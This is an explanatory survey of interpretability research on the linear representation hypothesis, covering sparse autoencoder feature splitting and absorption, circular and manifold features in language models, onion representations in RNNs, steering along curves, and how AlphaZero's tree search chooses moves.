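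Other variables might have no meaning outside the network's own procedure. For example, a program that repeats a step may keep a counter of the repetitions. The counter has a precise function, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a researcher looking for a common theme in the texts that activate it would probably find none. Smith thought it would be surprising if language models had no such counters, unless transformers can only do shallow computations, but he didn't claim to have found any.

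A direction's role may also vary with context. When Smith used sparse autoencoders to study how small language models handle relative clauses, several entries seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But the texts in the whole dataset that activated those entries most strongly suggested narrower meanings. He concluded that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which need not be the same everywhere.

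Finally, Smith suggested that circuits might be the basic parts of a network and features a by-product they sometimes produce, whereas the strong hypothesis treats features as the basic parts and circuits as the connections between them. For example, a network could find legal knight moves through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, with no direction for the rule about knights. Even if a network does have a feature for Arabic text, finding it doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic. The network might respond only to the letters, or also to grammar.

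The examples of dogs and coloured shapes are a problem for the idea that there is a single correct list of features. The loop counter is evidence against monosemanticity, but it could still be a direction. Only the suggestion about circuits challenges the strong linear representation hypothesis, and Smith offered it as a possibility and gave no experiment to support it.

### Larger dictionaries and different features

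Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested Smith's worry about combinations on GPT-2 small. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An entry that improved the reconstruction added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there.

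The second-smallest dictionary had 1,536 entries, of which 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smallest dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction. The smallest dictionary therefore lacked some features entirely, as well as representing others too coarsely.

Other entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several entries in a smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To break these up, the team trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of all 49,152 entries in one dictionary. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein combined entries for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked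 the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This is good evidence that large dictionaries learn combinations, but not that the parts are the network's real features. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The researchers also chose its size, so there is no more reason to consider its entries basic than those of the first autoencoder.

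In the comments on his essay, Smith wrote that the strong hypothesis seems to predict a set of true features that any wide enough dictionary should converge on, perhaps with a visible change in the error curve. Leask and colleagues' figures show no such change. The average squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 dictionary entries to 1.21 with 49,152, and then to 1.14 with 98,304. A defender of the hypothesis could still say that GPT-2 small has more features than the largest dictionary could hold.

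Disagreement between dictionaries of the same size is harder to explain. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared only 30% of their features. Results were more stable with the type of penalty described above than with a newer method that keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break up activations rather than as a list of the features the model actually uses.

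### Entries that miss cases

Larger dictionaries can split features harmlessly, as with the base64 feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary with one entry for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L", both easy to identify. They worried more about a related problem they named *feature absorption*, in which an entry seems to have a clear meaning but fails to activate in some cases that fit it.

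"A is for Absorption" studied how Google's Gemma-2-2B represents the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always clear. One dictionary entry seemed to mean "starts with S", with a fairly good F1 score of 0.81. It didn't activate on the word "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe detected the S. Instead, an entry for the word "short" activated. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main entry's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

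The team then ablated entries to see which ones the model used to name the first letter of "short". Ablating the "short" entry had by far the largest effect, but the effect was no longer significant if they removed the S component from the entry's direction beforehand. The model was therefore using a direction for S, but for this word the dictionary represented it as part of the "short" entry.

As with the blue square, the two features occur together: the word "short" always starts with S, so a single entry that combines them incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four made-up features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four entries recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, its entry absorbed the other's direction. In this second case, the autoencoder failed to recover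 the original features even though they were all linear and it had exactly the right number of entries.

Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those that used fewer entries at a time, so making dictionaries wider is unlikely to solve the problem.

### A fault in the network or in the method?

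Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the objective used to train sparse dictionaries produces splitting and absorption by itself, so neither effect shows that networks lack general features such as "dog". He proves that an optimal dictionary never contains an entry that is active only when another entry is active. Every labrador is a dog, so an optimal dictionary cannot have entries for both "labrador" and "dog", even if the network has a direction for each. It has to use categories that exclude one another, such as "labrador" and "any other dog". With enough entries, splitting continues until each activation has its own entry, except that activations along the same ray can share one.

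Dorrell's theory describes an idealised dictionary, but a real dictionary for GPT-2 small fitted it well. Among 3,700 of the dictionary's more active entries, which form about 14 million pairs, he found no pair that broke the rule on text like that used in training. He did find violations when he applied the dictionary to computer code or to French and German text.

The objective can also push the other way and merge specific concepts into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this happens if each active entry costs a fixed amount λ. Suppose *k* related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present at once, and each differs from their shared "fruit" direction by a distance α. Separate entries cost *k*λ and leave no error. One shared entry costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α² for each concept. The shared entry is therefore cheaper when

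λ > α²*k*/(*k* − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two concepts and 0.375 for three. In tests on artificial data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, although here the specific concepts lose their entries, whereas "short" kept its entry and took over part of a general one.

A dictionary's entries are therefore poor evidence about which concepts a network separates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, found no study showing that the entries produced by splitting have distinct causal roles. These problems count against the idea of a catalogue of features, but not against the strong linear representation hypothesis, because a network could represent everything as directions and still yield a misleading dictionary.

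Researchers have tried changing the training objective. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary trained as a series of nested dictionaries. The first group of entries must reconstruct the activation by itself, the first and second groups must do so together, and so on. The first group is small but has to cover many cases, so training favours general concepts there. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reviews toy experiments in which this method reduced absorption. But the researcher still chooses the group sizes, so the method does not settle how finely to divide the concepts.

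### Replies to the essay

Smith expected some readers to say that nobody held the view he was attacking. He called the view "extremely naive" and didn't know how many researchers would defend it outright. But he argued that people can rely on an assumption they would reject if it were spelled out, just as economists use models of fully rational people while knowing that people aren't fully rational. He also cited a tentative definition from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which describes a feature as a property that a large enough network will reliably reserve a neuron for. That definition makes sense only if such properties exist and networks give each one its own place.

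One commenter doubted that existing methods could tell whether the strong linear representation hypothesis was false or was true but involved features that people cannot understand, because researchers would find activity they couldn't explain in either case. Smith agreed that linearity alone was hard to test, and thought the field should try to formulate a version of the hypothesis that makes strong predictions. In a later exchange he said that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it clearly does a job in the network but does not break down into separate directions, and gave circular features as an example.

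Another commenter asked whether MLP layers, which are non-linear, were already a counterexample. Smith thought this was the most straightforward way to see them. But on the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition*, as he understood it, these layers approximately manipulate directions, and anything that doesn't fit acts as noise. One test is to replace an activation with a dictionary's reconstruction, which should do no harm if the missing part is noise. In Leask and colleagues' results, the reconstruction from the largest dictionary did 2% as much damage to GPT-2 small's predictions as setting the activation to zero. Zeroing a layer is extremely destructive, so 2% of that damage may still be significant. The missing part may also contain directions that the dictionary failed to find, so the result doesn't settle the question.

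A defender could instead loosen the definition of "feature" to include any structure researchers find. Smith accepted that this would rescue the hypothesis and called it a common move. He thought the strong version was valuable because evidence could refute it, an advantage that a vague version loses.

Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and put "is wrong" in the title of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He had come to think that a regress was fatal to any version of the hypothesis that included monosemanticity. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This resembles Ryle's argument about rules and has a similar limit, because the next layer can act on a direction by taking a weighted sum, which requires no understanding. The regress shows that a list of features leaves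 out the weights that give those features their effects, but it doesn't show that some features aren't directions.

### Making the claim falsifiable

Lee and colleagues argue in their 2026 survey that the weak hypothesis has the opposite problem. If it means only that *some* features are linear, no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature wasn't one of them. We can also infer little about one feature from evidence for another, even when they share a name. For example, one study of "gender" examined word pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another examined gender bias in sentences about a nurse. Results for one model also may not hold for another.

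Lee and colleagues define the strong hypothesis as a claim about all features, which a single clear counterexample would refute. Smith's wording covers only "the vast majority" of features, so a few counterexamples would not be enough, and nobody knows how to count a network's features to work out what share are counterexamples.

The survey's solution, as mentioned earlier, is for each claim to name a model *M*, a location *l* in it, a feature *f* and a distribution *D* of inputs. For an input *x*, let emb(*x*) be the activation at that location and *y*_f(*x*) the correct value of the feature. A loss function ℓ_f measures how wrong a prediction is, and ε is the largest average loss that the researcher will accept. The model represents the feature linearly if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* such that

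E[ℓ_f(*W* emb(*x*) + *b*, *y*_f(*x*))] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over inputs drawn from *D*. This is a claim about *forming* a representation, and a probe can test it. A claim about *using* one also specifies an intervention, I_f. The model uses the representation if replacing emb(*x*) with I_f(emb(*x*)) changes the output as a real change in the feature would.

The Othello network illustrates this. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the share of mistakes, and ε is 0.01. The claim that the network represents squares as "mine, yours or empty" passes at the best layer, where the linear probe was wrong only 0.4% of the time. The claim that it represents them as "black, white or empty" fails at every layer, because that probe was wrong at least 25% of the time. The experiments that changed a square's owner support the further claim that the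 network uses the "mine, yours or empty" representation.

Under this definition, a paper can no longer justify a linear method by citing evidence about a different feature or layer. Lee and colleagues found that many papers cite the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it. Those papers' observations remain valid, but a non-linear method might have found more.

The definition leaves the choice of ε to the researcher. If ε were 0.4, the network would count as representing the colour of each disc even at the earliest layer, where the probe got 62.2% right, barely better than guessing. So researchers still need baselines. The definition also doesn't require a feature to lie along one dimension, because *W* can combine the units in several ways at once. The four seasons in the first section, which form a loop, would meet the definition with no errors.

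## Features that need more than one dimension, 2024 to 2026

Real language models contain loops similar to the invented loop of seasons in the first section. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another.

### Why a circle needs two dimensions

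Seven days evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 are about 51.4 degrees apart. Their coordinates along Monday's direction are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the rest. As with the seasons, a linear probe can pick out each of the other days.

But no single line keeps the days in order. Along Monday's direction, Tuesday and Sunday fall at the same point. Tilting the line ten degrees towards Tuesday separates them, but the order becomes Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Every other line has the same problem, because the position along it rises around half of the circle and falls around the other half.

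A circle also suits arithmetic that wraps around. Moving two days ahead is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day, and a network can compute a fixed turn using only weighted sums. If the network numbered the days along a line, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, two days after Saturday would be 8, and it would need another step to get back to Monday.

### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues started from sparse autoencoders. As with the blue square, the penalty is smaller when one entry points straight at an activation than when two must be combined, so training favours many entries spread around the circle, with neighbours pointing in similar directions. The team grouped entries with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

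A flat cloud of points could still be two ordinary features side by side. The team therefore called a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. Real activations fit neither pattern exactly, so they used two scores:

- **Dependence** is how much one coordinate reveals about the other, measured in bits, at whichever rotation makes this smallest. A circle scores high because a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two values. The days scored 0.95 bits.
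- **Exclusivity** is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. Features that never occur together score high, because all the points where one of them is absent lie along a line. The days scored 47.5%, less than a typical group.

Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 entries ranked on both scores, days of the week came 9th, years of the 20th century 15th and months 28th. The team didn't know why they found so few other groups with a clear meaning.

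The scores don't depend on which point represents which day. Seven unrelated features that never occur together could also form a heptagon and get the same scores. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, five made-up features formed a pentagon in much the same way. Better evidence for a real circle is that the days are in order and intermediate times fall between them. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" towards Sunday.

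### Do the models use them?

To test this, Engels and colleagues asked three models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, although it has the circles too.

The team then fitted a linear probe that turns an activation into a point on the circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the point to Thursday's position and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by 2.58 on average, or odds of about 13 to 1 in its favour. Making the same change in the plane they had found with the autoencoder, which didn't use these questions, gave a gap of 2.01, or about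 7 to 1.

That plane also worked better at other layers. At layer 6 it gave a gap of 2.32, whereas the probe fitted at layer 8 left the two answers about even. When the team tested points all over the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day.

*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, shows that Mistral represents the answer on a circle as well. But the team found no small set of neurons that performs the rotation, so how the model adds the days remains unclear.

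These experiments refute the claim that every feature varies along a single line, at least if "day of the week" counts as one feature. A defender of the claim could still count seven features, one per day, each with its own direction. This would describe what the probes can detect, but it would leave out the order of the days, which the arithmetic depends on.

### Olah's broader definition of "linear"

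Engels and colleagues added "One-Dimensionally" to the later title because of a debate that the first version started. Olah's definition of linearity in Anthropic's updates requires only that features add and scale, not that each has one dimension. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense. In GPT-2, the distance from the centre reflects how strongly the feature is present, so the whole shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

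On this view, an activation *x* is still a sum over features,

*x* = *V*₁*f*₁ + *V*₂*f*₂ + *V*₃*f*₃ + …,

but each *f* can be a short list of numbers, such as a point on a circle, and each *V* is a matrix that places the list in the layer. If a list has only one number, its matrix is an ordinary direction. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, likewise considers curved features compatible with both linearity and superposition. He studied the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama 2-7B and found that they lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Weighted sums can roughly separate the decades along it.

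The broader definition accommodates the counterexample, but features that share the same directions would still be a problem for it. If each feature has a line, plane or other flat subspace of its own, researchers can read and change it there without disturbing the others.

### Position stored as size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found such a case in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and repeat them in order. The networks were gated recurrent units, which read one token at a time and store all information about earlier tokens in a single activation, the *state*. Networks of all sizes, from 48 to 1,024 units, reached at least 95% accuracy.

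In the smallest networks, a token's vector has the same direction in every position, and its length encodes the position. Suppose A has the vector (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), and the network multiplies them by 1 in the first position, 0.4 in the second and 0.16 in the third. The sequence A, B, A then gives the state (1.16, 0.4). The A component is larger, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1, 0), leaving (0.16, 0.4). Now the B component is larger, so it outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.4), leaving (0.16, 0), which is the final A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

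No weighted sum of the state's two numbers can directly distinguish A from B as the second token. Across the eight possible sequences of three tokens, the first number is 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56 when the second token is A, and 0, 0.16, 1 or 1.16 when it is B. No threshold separates the two groups, and the second number doesn't help because it is always 1.56 minus the first.

The team tested three accounts of how the real networks store a sequence. They changed a token according to each account and counted how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

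| Account tested | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each position has its own subspace | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Positions share directions but differ in size | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Probes gave a similar result. With 64 units, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and a probe with a hidden layer 4%, but a probe that removed tokens one at a time recovered 97%. When the team stopped feeding networks of this size their own outputs, the networks could no longer remove tokens one at a time, and a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences. Lack of space was therefore not the only reason the linear probe had recovered so few before.

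The onion is a stronger counterexample than the circle. A researcher can find the circle's plane and read the day there, but the second token in an onion has no subspace of its own, so the researcher must remove the first token before reading it. The state is still linear in one sense, since it is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each token in each position. But many of those vectors point in the same direction, so in Garg and colleagues' terms the features are linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

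The onion is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every feature in every trained network has its own direction or subspace, but not to Smith's weaker claim about "the vast majority" of features. The networks were tiny and trained on a simple task, the larger ones used separate subspaces, and an onion can only store items that the network will use in a fixed order. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation of this kind.

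### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of a curved feature, examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Language models learn to do this because much of their training text has lines of limited width. In one example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring the total to 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line. The model receives only tokens, with no information about their length, so it has to learn to count characters.

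Several attention heads count the characters in a line by combining rough estimates, based on how many tokens the line has and whether they are longer than average. Attention heads are the parts of an attention layer that each gather information from earlier tokens in their own way. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, or *manifold*, rather like a helix, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation.

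A linear probe still predicts the count very well (r² = 0.985), just as height alone is enough to tell how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase. A researcher who stopped at the probe could easily have concluded that the count lies along a line. The team began with one-dimensional probes and made little progress.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Placing 150 distinguishable counts along a straight line would require some very long vectors, while giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without such long vectors or so many dimensions.

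**Comparing the count with the width.** The line-break tokens carry a similar curve for the width of earlier lines. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other and respond most strongly where the two line up. As a simplified example, suppose both curves are circles on which each character takes up 2 degrees. A count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. A head that rotates the count forward by 16 degrees responds most strongly when 8 characters remain, whatever the width.

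If the count were one-dimensional, the head's output could not peak near the end of the line, because the head would in effect multiply the count by the width, and that product keeps growing as the line gets longer. The model uses several heads with different offsets because a single head can give similar outputs for different distances, such as 5 and 17 characters.

Late in the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a weighted sum can subtract the length from the characters left to test whether the word fits. If 8 characters are left and "aluminum" needs 9, counting the space before it, the result is negative and the word doesn't fit. On real activations, a linear rule of this kind ranked a place with a line break above one without a break 91% of the time.

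Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer seriously impaired only the prediction of line breaks. Replacing the part of the activation in that subspace with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary text diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break, whereas most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect.

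This result extends the case against one-dimensional features to a large commercial model, and here the researchers traced what the extra dimensions do. But it also supports the broader linear hypothesis, because the count has its own subspace, attention heads rotate it with a matrix, and the final decision is close to a weighted sum.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tried to reproduce the result in models that anyone can download. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of line breaks correctly, but the GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20%. Size was not the main reason, since the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, which predicted 63.8%. The better models represented the count along smooth curves, and three dimensions captured 94% to 98% of the variation. The study used only lines of 150 characters. It also did not intervene on the curves or test whether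 attention heads rotate them, so it reproduced the representation but not the mechanism.

### One curve or many features?

Gurnee and colleagues also found ten dictionary features that cover the character count in overlapping ranges. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. A count of 50 activates both, and their relative strengths show where the count falls within the overlap. Together the ten features closely reproduce the curve, so the team regards the curve and the features as two descriptions of the same thing.

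This result partly supports feature lists, because the list contained the information and led the team to the curve after probing alone had failed. But the rotation, which is one simple operation on the curve, becomes many separate interactions when described in terms of features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra difficulty a "complexity tax". The study also counts against monosemanticity, because many of these features seemed only vaguely related to line breaks when the team looked at the texts that activated them. Their roles became clear only from tests on specially prepared text.

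Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two clean ways for a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to represent a curve. A small, fixed group of entries can span the subspace that contains the curve, or each entry can cover its own stretch of the curve. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping entries. Among the entries for calendar years, some tracked the decade, while others tracked the last digit and so became active once every ten years. Rebuilding a curve took many more entries than its subspace has dimensions.

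A curve can be divided up in many equally good ways, which may explain why Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained on the same data disagree. Bhalla and colleagues also found that entries for the same curve need not point in similar directions, so the grouping method that revealed the days could miss other curves. Grouping entries by which ones are active together, or which exclude each other, worked better in their tests.

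### Steering along a curve

Steering with a fixed vector also causes problems when a feature lies on a curve. On the circle of days, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. Halfway along the straight line between them, an activation is 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where little information about the day remains. An activation moved around the circle instead stays at full strength as it passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

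Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions roughly matched the distribution. Its activations for distributions with averages between 300 and 700 formed a curve. Steering the activations in a straight line from 300 towards 700 could make the model predict numbers averaging 500, but with much too wide a spread. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to correct.

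*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering a model in a straight line made its output jump from one end of a range to the other, while steering along the curve formed by its representations took the output through the values between. In a network that predicts images of a car on a hill, straight-line steering produced a blurred car, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill.

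Following a curve usually requires labelled examples along it. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labelled averages or assumed shape, and that reliably produced the target answer on four arithmetic tasks. All these studies concern quantities or sequences with a known order. They don't show that traits such as those in Braun's experiments lie on curves. If some do, that would help explain why steering them was unreliable.

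These results refute the assumption that one fixed vector is enough to control any feature, but they are compatible with reading features linearly. In Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, linear probes identified the average with 87% to 99% accuracy depending on the layer, although a probe trained on one part of the curve worked only near that part.

### If any map is allowed

Researchers could use non-linear methods to study onions and curves, but a method that is too flexible can find anything. To show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers choose a map, usually a linear one, between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable through the map and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without any limit on the map,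 and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm.

Roughly, this is possible because an unlimited map can work like a lookup table. If every input produces a different activation, the table can label each activation with whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. When a test needs a combination of values that no input produces, the table can assign it a spare activation that happens to give the right output. The map then contains the algorithm, so the test provides almost no information about the network.

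The onion experiments show a mild form of this problem. Changing a token by size also worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, even though each position there had its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that their method was flexible enough to imitate that arrangement. In the small networks, they have more evidence than a successful edit. The linear alternatives failed, and the method was far from a lookup table, since it used one vector per token and a simple formula for how size changes with position.

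Sutter and colleagues' proof therefore doesn't support the strong linear representation hypothesis, but it does show that without the restriction to linear maps, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better fit. A claim that features can take any form would be even harder to refute than the weak hypothesis that Lee and colleagues criticised.

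## Where is the reason for a move chosen by tree search?

Smith argued in his 2024 essay that even if the strong feature hypothesis were true of AlphaZero's network, a complete list of the readable directions in it might not explain AlphaZero's moves. He imagined AlphaZero playing move A instead of move B, where A is much stronger, and asked whether we could find the knowledge that A is better in some internal representation. He thought we sometimes could, because the network's value output carries information about who stands better. But if AlphaZero played A because a very deep search found the positions after A to be worth more on average, there may be no explicit reasons anywhere below the level of the whole system, and the preference for A would be what Dennett calls tacit.

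Smith conceded that something in the system presumably represents the decision explicitly, since the program plays one of the moves, but his claim is about the reasons for that decision. Testing that claim requires looking more closely at how the search works.

### The rule that guides the search

AlphaZero's search comes from AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program for the board game Go, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For each legal move in a position, the program stores the policy's probability *P*, the visit count *N* and the average value *Q* of the positions the move has led to. On each pass, or *simulation*, it follows the moves with the highest score:

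score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √(total visits) / (1 + *N*).

*Q* runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploring, which is larger for moves that the policy rated highly. The bonus shrinks each time the search follows the move, because *N* is in the denominator. "Total visits" counts the visits to all the moves available in that position, so a move's bonus grows slowly while the search follows other moves. The constant *c* sets the weight of the bonus relative to *Q*. Early in a search, the choice depends mostly on the bonus, so the program follows the network's first guesses. After enough visits, the bonus is small and the choice depends mostly on the averages, *Q*.

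The program applies the same rule at every depth, counting values from the point of view of the player to move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that Leela uses almost the same rule. The main differences are that *c* grows slowly during the search and that unvisited moves start from an estimated value. Leela also scores checkmates and draws exactly, without calling the network.

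### A search that overturns the network's first guess

In this example, a position has only two legal moves, A and B, and *c* is 1. The policy gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.7. Unvisited moves have a *Q* of 0, and the first tie goes to the move with the higher probability. The network evaluates the first position the search reaches after A as slightly bad, at −0.1, and the first after B as slightly good, at +0.2. Every later evaluation is +0.6 after A and −0.3 after B.

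| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Evaluation | A: visits and average | B: visits and average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | B | +0.2 | 0 | 1, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | B | −0.3 | 0 | 2, −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.28 | A | −0.1 | 1, −0.10 | 2, −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.35 | B | −0.3 | 1, −0.10 | 3, −0.13 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | B | −0.3 | 1, −0.10 | 4, −0.18 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.14 | A | +0.6 | 2, 0.25 | 4, −0.18 |
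| 7 | 0.49 | 0.17 | A | +0.6 | 3, 0.37 | 4, −0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.20 | A | +0.6 | 4, 0.43 | 4, −0.18 |
| 9 | 0.59 | 0.22 | A | +0.6 | 5, 0.46 | 4, −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.25 | A | +0.6 | 6, 0.48 | 4, −0.18 |

Before the third simulation, for example, the search has made two visits, both to B. A's score is 0 + 0.3 × √2 / 1 = 0.42, and B's is −0.05 + 0.7 × √2 / 3 = 0.28, so the search tries A. The evaluation is poor, and the search returns to B for the next two simulations. By the sixth simulation, B's average has fallen far enough that the search tries A again, and from then on A's average keeps its score above B's. After ten simulations A has six visits and B has four, so the program plays A, although the policy gave B more than twice A's probability.

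### What is stored where

The search's result is the visit counts at the root of the tree, 6 and 4. These are explicit, since they sit in a known place in memory and the program reads them to choose its move. Smith conceded this part. But the counts don't contain the reason for the move, since they would be the same whether A wins a pawn or traps a queen.

The evaluations come from separate runs of the network. This example used eleven runs. One was on the current position and supplied the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the other ten were on positions further ahead. Each run has its own activations, and the search keeps only the outputs. The activations for the current position came first, so they can hold at most a forecast of the other ten results, and here the forecast was wrong.

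The grounds for preferring move A over move B are spread across many entries in the search tree, where positions after A repeatedly got good evaluations and positions after B repeatedly got bad ones. The rule that turned this pattern into a choice is in the program's code. The program executes the rule without representing it, just as one version of Cummins's imaginary chess program executed its instruction to bring out the queen.

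The comparison that made A win takes place outside the network, so no direction in any single activation contains it. In this sense Smith is right, and would still be right if every feature of the network were linear, localised and easy to understand.

His conclusion that the reasons may exist only "at the level of the entire system" goes a little too far, though. The tree is one part of the system, and anyone can save and inspect it as ordinary data. The tree and the selection rule are enough to reproduce the choice exactly. But the tree contains moves, counts and averages, not reasons in chess terms such as "Black's king is exposed".

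### How much the search adds

This matters in practice because AlphaGo Zero's search changed the network's choice of move often enough to make the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues entered the network in a tournament without search, always playing its most probable move. It was rated 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program with five seconds per move. On this scale, a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player should win about 75% of the time. Without search, the strongest Go program of 2017 was therefore slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144.

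The gap is smaller in chess, at least with a short search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela. The "policy only" version plays the most probable move. The "value only" version tries each legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent with the worst value, so it already looks one move ahead.

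| Program | Policy only | Value only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

By the usual rating formula, Leela's policy alone would score about 4% against Leela with 400 simulations. These ratings can't be compared with those for Go, because the games, opponents and amounts of search differ. They are also a poor guide to how the programs would do against people. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) mentions an online bot that used only Leela's policy and was rated over 2,600 in fast games, clearly below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

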